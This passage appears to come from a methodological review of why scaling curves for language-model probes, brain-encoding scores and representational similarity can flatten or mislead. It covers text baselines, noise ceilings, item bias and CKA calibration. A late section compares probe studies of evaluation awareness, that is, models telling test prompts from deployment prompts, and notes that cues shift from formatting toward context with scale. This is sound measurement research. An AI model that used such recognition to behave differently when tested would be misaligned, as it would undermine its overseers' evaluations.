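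In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs, so a model that reads only the list of moves has to compute who owns each square. Garg built a baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, and it got 80 per cent of squares right. A linear probe on Othello-GPT, a model trained on such move lists, got 74 per cent when the labels were black, white and empty. When the labels were mine, theirs and empty, relative to the player about to move, the probe got 99 per cent and the baseline got 81. A scaling study using the first set of labels might have measured only disc placement, and in one using the second set, larger models could have gained at most one percentage point.

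The recovered share also depends on which baseline the researcher picks. A nonlinear probe on the black-and-white labels recovers 72 per cent of the headroom above a baseline that uses only the square and the move number, but 45 per cent above the one that takes into account who placed each disc. Garg recommends fixing the baseline before looking at any probe scores, which seems essential for the share to mean much.

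The truth probes sort true statements from false ones. On two datasets of number comparisons, word and character features alone reach 0.97 and 0.99 accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on either dataset can't show growth at any model size. Testing the probe on a different kind of statement removes these text cues. When Garg trained the text baseline on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, about chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on this transfer at both 13 and 70 billion parameters. Text cues can't explain that flat result, but it is still a task ceiling because accuracy could rise by only another 0.03.

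Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and the text baselines between 0.92 and 0.98. Chatbots wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording reveals the attribute. For age, the headroom is 0.02. With a test set of 600 to 900 conversations, the score has a standard error of about 0.005, a quarter of that headroom. Dividing by such a small headroom also makes U erratic. It ranges from −0.24 to 0.27 across the four attributes, although no probe differs from its baseline by more than about two points. These scores can't show whether the model represents its user, and repeating the study on larger models would not help.

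In many safety datasets, word counts alone can help predict the label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* checked 14 public datasets, and a classifier that only counts words scored an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on them. Probes on a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with all the available labels, scored between 0.898 and 1.000. The study therefore built pairs of examples that share every word except those that decide the label, such as a true and a false statement about where a person served. On these pairs, probe error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, or by about 14 per cent for each doubling in size. Plotted as AUROC, this trend bends towards 1 and looks like saturation, but the error follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. Even carefully built pairs can contain other clues to the label. For given names, one of the relations in the test set,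 a classifier that saw only the text still reached an AUROC of 0.85.

How far a probe can outscore text features also depends on what it predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends scored 98.2 per cent, but text features reached 94.0 to 95.2, mostly because of the year in the question. A probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat text features by 7.4 points. Researchers can also use examples whose surface cues mislead. On 220 such queries in *Structured but Silent* (2026), text classifiers got all three labels right in 36 to 39 per cent of cases and the probe in 60 per cent.

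### Control tasks, description length and conditional probing

Earlier researchers worried more about the probe than about the input, because a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes on these labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 on random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2. They called the difference selectivity, and by this measure the linear probe was much better, at 26.0 points against 4.5.

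Ranking hidden states by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In ELMo, an early language model, a probe on the first layer was more accurate than one on the second (97.2 to 96.6) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorize their labels. Two models of different sizes could differ in the same way.

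*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's success on a control task may come partly from the hidden states. Control tasks are still used. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat it. But shuffled or random labels don't help when the input itself reveals the answer. For example, if a user's words reveal their age, a probe that uses those words will easily beat its control, because the link between the words and age is real.

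*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. One way to calculate this is to train the probe on a small part of the data, use it to encode the next part, retrain on both, and continue to the end. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. On ELMo's first layer, probes reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random tags, but the codes were 85 and 470 kilobits long.

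Code length can therefore separate models whose accuracies are all near the maximum. The number of labels a probe needs can also separate models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, and the one on the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. Neither measure removes the cues in the text, though, and a strong cue also makes labels quick to learn.

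Conditional probing deals with cues directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, trained one probe on the baseline features B and another on B together with the hidden state H:

gain = score(B and H) − score(B)

They combine the two because a hidden state may drop information that the baseline has. For example, a state might encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Such words are rare, so a probe on this state would score lower than a probe on the words, even though the state contains exactly the information of interest. In RoBERTa, another early language model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word was fading.

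In the New York result, a score of 0.22 against a baseline of 0.33 shows that the hidden state predicts location worse than spelling does, but the state could still contain a rough map without the spelling. A probe on both together would show whether the hidden state adds information about location that the spelling lacks. Garg ran that comparison for Othello, where adding the hidden state to the placement features lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white and raised it by 0.18 for mine and theirs.

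A conditional gain doesn't show how large the gain could have been. In the meta-analysis experiment, which used linear probes throughout, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed. The headroom, or largest possible gain, also roughly halved, so the gain's share of it stayed at 0.95. The drop in gain alone would suggest a worse representation.

### When the maximum is unknown

Outside Othello, where the moves determine the board, Garg could not estimate the maximum for the language-model probes and set it to 1. An estimate would not have solved the problem, because the letter sequences in a place name nearly determine the name, and an ideal reader with a good atlas could look up the coordinates from either. By the strict definitions, the baseline and maximum would then be almost equal, leaving no headroom to measure.

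The comparison makes sense only in terms of usable information, the idea behind conditional probing. Usable information measures how well a given kind of decoder can predict the target, even if an unlimited one could do better. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original but is far less useful to a reader without the key. Garg's text baseline is what simple decoders can learn from spelling and the probe's training data. The headroom above it is whatever the language model adds through knowledge or computation, and nobody knows how much there is to add.

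The unknown maximum matters little when comparing models on the same data. Each model's share is its score divided by that maximum, so the maximum cancels out of the ratio between two models' shares. For world places, the 70-billion-parameter model recovers 1.11 times as much as the 7-billion one, whatever the maximum is.

The unknown maximum matters when a curve goes flat below 1. Suppose that models larger than those tested stopped at 0.91 on world places. If the maximum is 1, they lack location information that could be inferred from the names. If ambiguous names and errors in the coordinates cap the score at 0.93, they have little room to improve. A nonlinear probe on the largest Llama-2 model reached 0.926, so the maximum can't be much lower than that. The linear probe's share on that model then lies between 0.77 and 0.95, so either explanation is still possible.

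A weak decoder can underestimate the maximum score. In Garg's meta-analysis task, a linear decoder estimates the maximum at 0.63, but the exact value is 0.82. A probe score near 0.6 then seems to be 95 per cent of the maximum, and a researcher would wrongly attribute a plateau to the data.

The baseline is more certain. If a text classifier scores 0.98, the text is enough to reach 0.98, and a better classifier could only raise that figure. So a researcher doesn't need to know the maximum score to dismiss a flat curve as uninformative, but does need it to call the curve a capability limit. Requiring a fixed margin over the text baseline doesn't solve the problem either. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires its compositional probes to beat a word-frequency baseline by at least 10 points, which is sensible until the baseline passes 90 per cent and even a perfect probe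 would fail.

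## Noise in the target: why brain-similarity scores level off

A probe for an Othello board has an exact target. Some studies instead use hidden states to predict recordings of human brain activity. These recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation with them well below 1. Researchers can estimate this limit by repeating the measurement on the same person or by comparing people with one another.

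### From hidden states to a brain score

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies of language models, 22 of which used an encoding model. In a typical study, people listen to a story while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen every two seconds in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. The researcher runs the transcript through a language model, stores each word's hidden state at one layer, and resamples these vectors to one per scan. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the researcher predicts each scan from the vectors about 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier.

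For each voxel, the researcher fits a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the recording from these vectors, then uses it to predict the response to a story left out of the fitting. The brain score is the correlation between prediction and recording, averaged over voxels.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

Part of a voxel's response recurs whenever the person hears the same story, and the rest is noise. Call the variances of these parts S and N. Averaging over n hearings leaves S unchanged and cuts the noise to N/n, so the highest correlation any model could reach with the average is

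ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

When a voxel's noise variance N is four times its signal variance S, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single hearing and 0.85 for the average of ten. A score of 0.4 is close to the maximum for one hearing but less than half the maximum for ten. Researchers estimate N from how much recordings of the same moment vary between hearings. Averaging n hearings gives a recording whose variance over time is S + N/n, so subtracting N/n gives S.

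If each person hears a story only once, researchers have to estimate the ceiling from other people's recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used by most of the language studies it lists. Researchers use regression to predict one person's recording from those of the others, repeat this with larger and larger groups, and extrapolate the accuracy to an infinitely large group. They then divide the model's brain score by this ceiling. A normalized score of 1 means the model predicts a person's recording as well as other people's recordings do.

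### From steady growth to a plateau at 3 billion parameters

Early studies found that brain scores rose steadily with model size. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between brain score and the logarithm of model size, though the correlation was weaker on a dataset with only five participants. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) compared 28 models and found that the left hemisphere's advantage over the right also grew with model size.

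In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used 20 hours of fMRI recordings from each of three people. The OPT models' brain-similarity scores rose by about 4.4 per cent for every tenfold increase in size from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, then levelled off. Antonello and colleagues attributed the levelling off to the regression, which uses each model's vectors at four time delays. The 30-billion-parameter model has vectors of 7,168 numbers, which gives 28,672 predictors. The 66-billion-parameter model gives 36,864, more than the roughly 33,000 time points available for fitting.

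Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found a plateau at a tenth of that size. They used recordings of nine people listening to eleven radio stories, ten for fitting (3,737 time points, or about two hours) and one for testing (291 time points). The models came from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Oota and colleagues took each model's best layer and divided its score by a ceiling estimated from other participants. These are the normalized scores for Qwen2.5:

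| Parameters | Whole brain | Angular gyrus | Inferior frontal gyrus | Auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 7 billion | 0.895 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 14 billion | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Over the whole brain, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 1.5-billion one by 0.07. In a paired comparison across participants, the 3-billion and 14-billion models differed by only 0.0004, less than the difference between their rounded means. The smallest model trailed the 3-billion one by 0.10 in the LLaMA family and by 0.19 in the DeepSeek family. Oota and colleagues conclude that about 3 billion parameters are enough, but they call this a local plateau and don't claim it overturns the earlier scaling laws.

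### Models, recordings or stimuli

Larger models may really be no better at predicting the brain. In vision, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) tested over 600 models and found that their similarity to neural recordings levelled off with scale, while their similarity to behaviour kept rising.

But the brain score in Oota's study also seems insensitive to some large changes in a model. Oota and colleagues compressed the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPTQ, which stores weights in fewer bits. The model's probe score on one test of bridging (linking a phrase to something mentioned earlier) fell from 0.80 to 0.43, but its brain score fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. So the brain score may also barely change when a larger model gains an ability like this.

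There are also too few recordings to rule out modest growth. The reported comparison between models with 3 and 14 billion parameters implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly ±0.03 around zero. At the growth rate that Antonello and colleagues found, the same increase in size would add just under 0.03 to a score of 0.92, so the study can barely distinguish a plateau from the earlier trend. The tests may also have included fewer participants than the paper states. A t-value of 4.89 gives the reported p-value of 0.004 with six participants, but about 0.001 with nine, and the reported standard errors are also consistent with six.

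The regression has too little data by Antonello's standard, too. Qwen2.5's vectors contain between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers, so four delays give 6,144 to 20,480 predictors for 3,737 time points. This shortage could lower the larger models' scores most. But Antonello and colleagues found that larger models tended to beat smaller ones even with an hour of recordings, so a shortage of data doesn't always flatten the curve.

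The stimuli may also hide growth. Oota and colleagues gave the models at most 20 words of context, whereas Antonello and colleagues gave them up to 512 tokens. If a larger model is better at following a long story, a 20-word limit would leave little room for that to raise its score. Oota and colleagues found the same plateau when the participants read instead of listening, but the stories were the same, so this doesn't rule out the stimuli as the cause. In auditory cortex, the scores are flat at about 0.6, well below the ceiling. The participants heard a voice and the models received only a transcript, so a text model probably can't reach that ceiling at any size.

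Whether brain similarity rises with model size can depend on the task and the brain region. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), similarity rose with model size for a creative task and a brain network associated with creativity. It did not rise significantly for a non-creative task or for a network involved in movement and touch.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish a capability limit at 3 billion parameters. Running the Qwen models on the 20-hour recordings would be a good test. If the plateau moved to larger models as the number of training stories increased, the recordings would be the cause. If it stayed at 3 billion, the models or the stimuli would be more likely causes. Modern 3-billion-parameter models, trained on far more text, may also have learned what OPT needed 30 billion parameters to represent.

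### Comparing trained models with untrained twins

Larger models have longer vectors, which give the regression more predictors. This can raise the score even if the model has learned nothing, because a large random network mixes its recent inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures happen to track the response. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, therefore compared each model with an untrained twin that has the same architecture and vector length but random weights:

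contribution of training = score(trained) − score(untrained)

They tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose hidden states are vectors of 512 to 5,120 numbers. The targets were two fMRI datasets and three datasets of reading times, which researchers predict from hidden states in much the same way as fMRI data. Testing four layer depths on each of the five datasets gave 20 comparisons.

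On four of the five datasets, the untrained models' scores rose with size at every depth. Training's contribution shrank significantly with size in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and on three datasets it fell to about zero at a few billion parameters. So at least part of the growth that earlier studies reported may come from longer vectors.

Other evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite work by AlKhamissi and colleagues that selected a fixed number of units from each model and found neither growth nor decline. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), untrained models predicted brain activity very poorly, and in a family of models that differed only in size, larger models were more similar to the brain. One of the paper's measures compares the order of a model's layers with the order of the brain's responses after each word. It correlated at 0.87 with the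 logarithm of model size, and longer vectors are a less obvious explanation for that growth.

### How to argue against a ceiling

A noise ceiling could also make the measured contribution of training shrink. Suppose noise caps the correlation at 0.32. As models grow, the untrained score rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and the trained score from 0.28 to 0.31. The difference between them falls from 0.13 to 0.06, but only because the trained score is close to the cap.

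Lin and colleagues checked for this by dividing their scores by ceilings from a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, 0.76 for one set of reading times and 0.32 for the Pereira fMRI dataset. The contribution of training still shrank with size, but this adds no evidence, since dividing every score in a dataset by the same number can't change the direction of a trend. The divided scores for the reading times do show that the larger models had plenty of room to improve, because every model stayed far below 1.

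On Pereira, the scores were closer to the ceiling, and the 12-billion-parameter model reached it at one of the four depths. Lin and colleagues reply that the contribution of training had already dropped to zero in smaller models, whose scores were still far from the ceiling, so the ceiling can't explain the drop.

Two details of this check are worth copying. Lin and colleagues took the ceiling from human data. Taking it from the height at which the models' own curve flattened would have made the argument circular. They also compared the ceiling with the full score, including the part that simple text features explain, because noise limits the full score. Including that part matters on Pereira, where a sentence's position and length alone reach a correlation of 0.149, nearly half the ceiling.

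The check has gaps. Lin and colleagues had published ceilings for only two of their five datasets. A noise ceiling is also the limit for an ideal predictor, so a regression with too little data can level off far below it. On the Pereira dataset, they fitted up to 5,120 predictors to about 308 sentences per person in one experiment and 195 in the other. They had 384,984 reading-time measurements, so neither noise nor a shortage of data is a likely explanation there. On that dataset, training's contribution shrank significantly at three of the four depths, but it fell to zero only on other datasets, where the evidence is weaker.

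### When the ceiling itself is wrong

Maier and colleagues derived formulas for the common estimators and tested them on simulated and real recordings. If one person responds in the same way at every repetition, the method based on the variance between repetitions gives the right ceiling for long recordings. Estimates from other people are usually too low. Two people may respond to the same features of a story but combine them differently in each voxel, so other people's recordings can't fully reproduce one person's response. For long recordings,

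estimated ceiling = true ceiling × cos α

where α is the angle between the person's noise-free response and the closest combination of the other recordings. If α is 40 degrees, a true ceiling of 0.30 appears to be 0.23. A model with a raw score of 0.21 then seems to have reached 91 per cent of the maximum, when it has reached only 70 per cent. Shorter recordings and the usual extrapolation to an infinite group lower the estimate further. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many published scores exceed their ceilings, as Oota's do in the angular gyrus.

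An underestimated ceiling would not weaken Lin's argument, because the models would be even further from the true limit than they seemed. But it would weaken the claim that Oota's plateau is due to noise, since a normalized score of 0.92 could leave plenty of room for growth. The ceiling can also be overestimated if the same noise recurs in several recordings, because the estimators count it as signal. A model at its limit could then look as if it had room to improve.

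An error in one voxel's ceiling cancels out when models are compared on that voxel, but it can distort comparisons of averages over many voxels. Oota and colleagues included voxels with ceilings as low as 0.05. At that ceiling, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes a normalized difference of 0.2. Antonello and colleagues limited this effect by treating every ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25.

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to that score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. In the 40-degree example, the interval would be 0.21 to 0.91, which contains the true value of 0.70.

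## Whether a score means the same in small and large models

A noise ceiling comes from the recordings, so it is the same for every model, but other distortions differ between models. A larger model is usually wider and deeper, and it may respond to different cues in the same stimuli, so the same formula can measure something different in it than in a smaller model.

Educational testers call the condition that rules this out measurement invariance. At any given ability, the distribution of the score x must not depend on the group that the test-taker belongs to:

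P(x | θ, group) = P(x | θ)

In a scaling study, the groups can be model families or model sizes.

### An item that is harder for one family

Invariance can fail for a single item. An item shows differential item functioning when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Suppose an item has difficulty b = 0 for models of family A and b = 2 for models of family B, perhaps because B's tokenizer breaks up a key word. Under the Rasch model, an AI model with ability θ = 1 succeeds with probability 0.73 if it is in family A and 0.27 if it is in family B.

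Now suppose that half the items on a test behave like this and the other half have b = 0 for everyone:

| Model | θ | Ordinary items | Items harder for B | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B, medium | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| B, large | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Within either family, the total rises with ability. But if a study takes its small model from family A and its medium model from family B, both totals are 0.50, even though the medium model's ability is a full unit higher. Studies of open models often mix families this way because few families cover a wide range of sizes.

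Dhar and colleagues tested for such items across languages instead of families. They estimated difficulties separately for each translation of a benchmark. Because the zero of each scale is arbitrary, they aligned the scales using anchors, which are items whose difficulty they could treat as unchanged. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, then tested whether each remaining item had shifted relative to English. On the mathematics set, 48 per cent of the tested items had shifted significantly, with an average shift of 1.14 units. On MMLU it was 32 per cent, with an average shift of 1.50. Translation probably disturbs items more than a change of model family does, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in scaling studies.

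The method can't detect a shift that affects all items equally, because such a shift looks the same as a difference in ability. So the researcher needs a reason other than the scores to trust the anchors.

Most scaling studies also have too few models to test single items. Even if the researcher knows every ability exactly and the item is well matched to the models, the standard error of one item's shift is about 1.3 units with five models per family, so a shift of 1.14 would go unnoticed. Pooling fifty similar items and comparing them with fifty anchors reduces the standard error to about 0.25.

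### Wider and deeper models look more alike

Some internal measures compare the hidden states of two models on the same inputs. Huh and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model processes text and the other images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from increases in the models' width (the length of their hidden states) and depth (the number of layers).

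Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a popular measure of this kind. Let X contain one model's hidden states for n inputs, one row per input, and let Y contain the other model's. After subtracting the average of each column,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of hidden states have the same geometry, apart from rotation and scale. Unrelated models ought to score 0, but they don't. XᵀY has an entry for every pair of components, random components correlate slightly by chance, and squaring keeps these accidents from cancelling. For pure noise in two models of width d, the expected CKA works out at roughly d/(d + n).

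A real similarity between the models doesn't remove the inflation. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA of two partly similar models approaches 1 as they get wider. In their idealized setting, with a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,024 inputs, the expected scores are approximately:

| Width | Chance level | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
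| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The raw score more than doubles while the true similarity stays the same.

Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower than this formula gives. Gröger and colleagues estimate it with a permutation null. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in one model faces a random input in the other, and compute the similarity again. After a few hundred shuffles (200 in their synthetic tests), they take a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a raw score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

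calibrated = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Subtracting τ moves a score of τ to 0, and dividing by 1 − τ keeps a perfect match at 1. In the idealized example, setting τ to the chance level recovers the true value of 0.25 at every width.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 scores and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once and use the highest score from each shuffle to build the null distribution. Calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't account for picking the highest score.

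They then repeated the original comparison on 1,024 image–text pairs with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's performance ranking:

| Measure | What it compares | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall geometry after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
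| Mutual nearest neighbours | which inputs lie closest to which | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | CKA limited to shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Researchers compute the mutual-nearest-neighbours score by listing the ten closest inputs to each input in both models and counting the overlap. Unrelated models overlap by about 1 per cent (10/1,023) whatever their width, which explains why calibration changes the score so little. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models grow, they become more alike in which inputs are neighbours but not in the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

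The correlation of 0.45 that remains for CKA is weak evidence of a trend and doesn't rule one out. The calibrated score also has a floor, because it sets everything below τ to zero. If the calibrated curve is flat at zero, the similarity is too small to detect with that number of inputs, but it could still be growing.

Gröger's result concerns how scores change with model size, and scores can show a strong trend even when they are all low. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with one another and found much weaker agreement within small neighbourhoods (about 0.10) than overall (about 0.53).

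Differences in width can also hide an increase in similarity. Canonical correlation analysis looks for matching directions in two models, and the average correlation expected by chance peaks when the width is about equal to the number of inputs, then falls at larger widths. If the raw score with 1,024 inputs were the same at widths of 1,024 and 4,096, similarity above chance would therefore have grown.

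The other model in the comparison may also cause a flat similarity curve. When Gröger and colleagues compared language models with video models, agreement on neighbours rose with language-model size only for the two largest video models. With the smaller video models, agreement stayed low at every language-model size.

### Two studies of evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported a power law for how well a probe separates test prompts from deployment prompts, and Manek found no such law within model families. The two studies use nearly the same probe. At each layer, both subtract the average hidden state for deployment prompts from the average for test prompts to get a direction, using the same 203 synthetic pairs. One of these prompts is a direct question about whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation.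 Both studies then project the hidden states of 400 other prompts onto the direction, average over the tokens of each prompt, and report the layer that best separates test from deployment.

The choice of models differs more. The power-law study counts 15 models, but the ones it names outside Qwen add up to ten, so its main curve seems to rest on ten. Five of these are Gemma 3 models, no other family has more than two sizes, and only one model is larger than 27 billion parameters. Size and family are therefore hard to separate, as in the example with families A and B. Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, and looked for a trend within each family:

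| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
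| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The fall from 3 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen and the decline in Gemma are too large to be sampling noise, but the difference between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models could be noise. The search over layers doesn't explain much either. If every layer contained only noise, the best of 20 independent layers would differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 on average, and the best of 80 by about 0.08.

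A probe fixed near the top of the network would miss the peaks of the two largest Qwen models. A probe fixed in the middle would be close to the peak of the 7-billion-parameter model, which is lower in the network than any other in the family, but far from the peaks of most of the other models.

Searching all layers avoids that error, but the scores from two models' best layers may not measure the same thing. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available in early layers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model doesn't fit this idea. Its best layer is at a relative depth of 0.021, which is layer 1 of 48, and Manek reads the hidden state before the layer's attention step. By that count, the probe works on bare token embeddings, which contain no information about the rest of the prompt, and its output averaged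 over the tokens is a weighted word count. The score of 0.754 would then be a surface baseline, and the smaller models might score about the same at their first layer. That comparison remains untested because the paper reports only each model's best layer.

The power-law study also found early peaks, at layer 2 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 3 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Manek's checks don't suggest that Qwen had memorized the test data. When given the first 60 per cent of a question, no model reproduced much of the rest, and every model assigned the test questions lower probability than matched ones. Differences in vocabulary between the two kinds of prompt would explain an early peak without memorization.

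Other work also suggests that surface features contribute a good deal to these scores. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes trained on benchmark prompts fail on free-form prompts, even when content and style stay the same. But format may not fully explain the scores. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment by Devbunova that used a paired design to separate format from context and found a genuine context signal.

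The cues that models use to recognise a test may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorted the reasons models gave for judging a prompt to be a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and other artificial features made up over 90 per cent of the reasons. At around 12 billion, the share was about 60 per cent, and most of the rest was recognition of known benchmarks or reasoning about the situation. The comparison covers only a few models, and a model's stated reasons may not match what a probe picks up. But if the shift is real, a heavily formatted test prompt is easy for both small and larger models to recognise, while one with no telltale formatting is much harder for the small ones. The same models could then show a flat curve on a dataset of formatted prompts and a rising curve on a dataset of unformatted ones.

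### Dominant directions that mask the rest

Even at the right layer, a few directions can dominate a measure. The squared distance between two hidden states is a sum over all directions. If one direction contributes 900 and a hundred others contribute 1 each, the first makes up 90 per cent of the total, so a measure based on distance mostly reflects that direction.

Such directions are common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of components 10 to 100 times as large as the median in every transformer tested. They often have little effect on the output. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), changing hidden states along the eight directions with the most variance moved the output one-fifth as much as changing them along random directions.

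In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (2026), Xu tested whether such directions distort comparisons between model sizes. Xu measured whether distances between hidden states align more with the directions used by the unembedding (the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores) than with random sets of the same number of directions. In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families, peak alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above random.

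In the late layers, small models (hidden states with at most 1,024 components) gradually lost the alignment during training while large models (at least 2,048 components) kept it, even though the small models' predictions kept improving. A few dominant directions in the small models had moved away from the readout and masked the underlying structure. When Xu removed these directions, the alignment returned.

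Masking made the small Pythia models look worse than they were, which exaggerated the benefit of size. If the dominant directions had grown in the larger models instead, masking could have flattened a rising curve. How much masking distorts a result depends on the measure. A trained linear probe can learn to give a noisy dominant direction little weight, but CKA and the difference-of-averages probes in the two evaluation-awareness studies can't.

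The masking result needs replication. Xu has since rewritten the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), and its main text no longer reports the masking result. The new experiments do support the broader worry about distances. In ten models, Xu changed the last hidden state along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. So two hidden states can be close together and still lead to different predictions.

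Restricting a measure to the dominant direction can mislead too. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that larger models spread their emotion vectors over more directions. It counted them with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If k directions share the variance equally, PR is k. It rose from 6.9 in the smallest base model to 8.4 in the largest. The first principal direction therefore accounted for a smaller share of the variance in larger models, although they represented emotions no less distinctly. A study that used this share as its score would have reported a decline.

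### Checks before comparing sizes

Researchers can search every model at the same number of evenly spaced depths, choose the best layer using half of the items, and report its score on the other half. They can also publish the score at every layer, starting with the token embeddings, with no extra work. If the embeddings score as high as the best layer, the measure reflects word choice. If the best layer suddenly moves from one end of the network to the other between model sizes, researchers have reason to compare what the probes respond to before drawing a curve through their scores.

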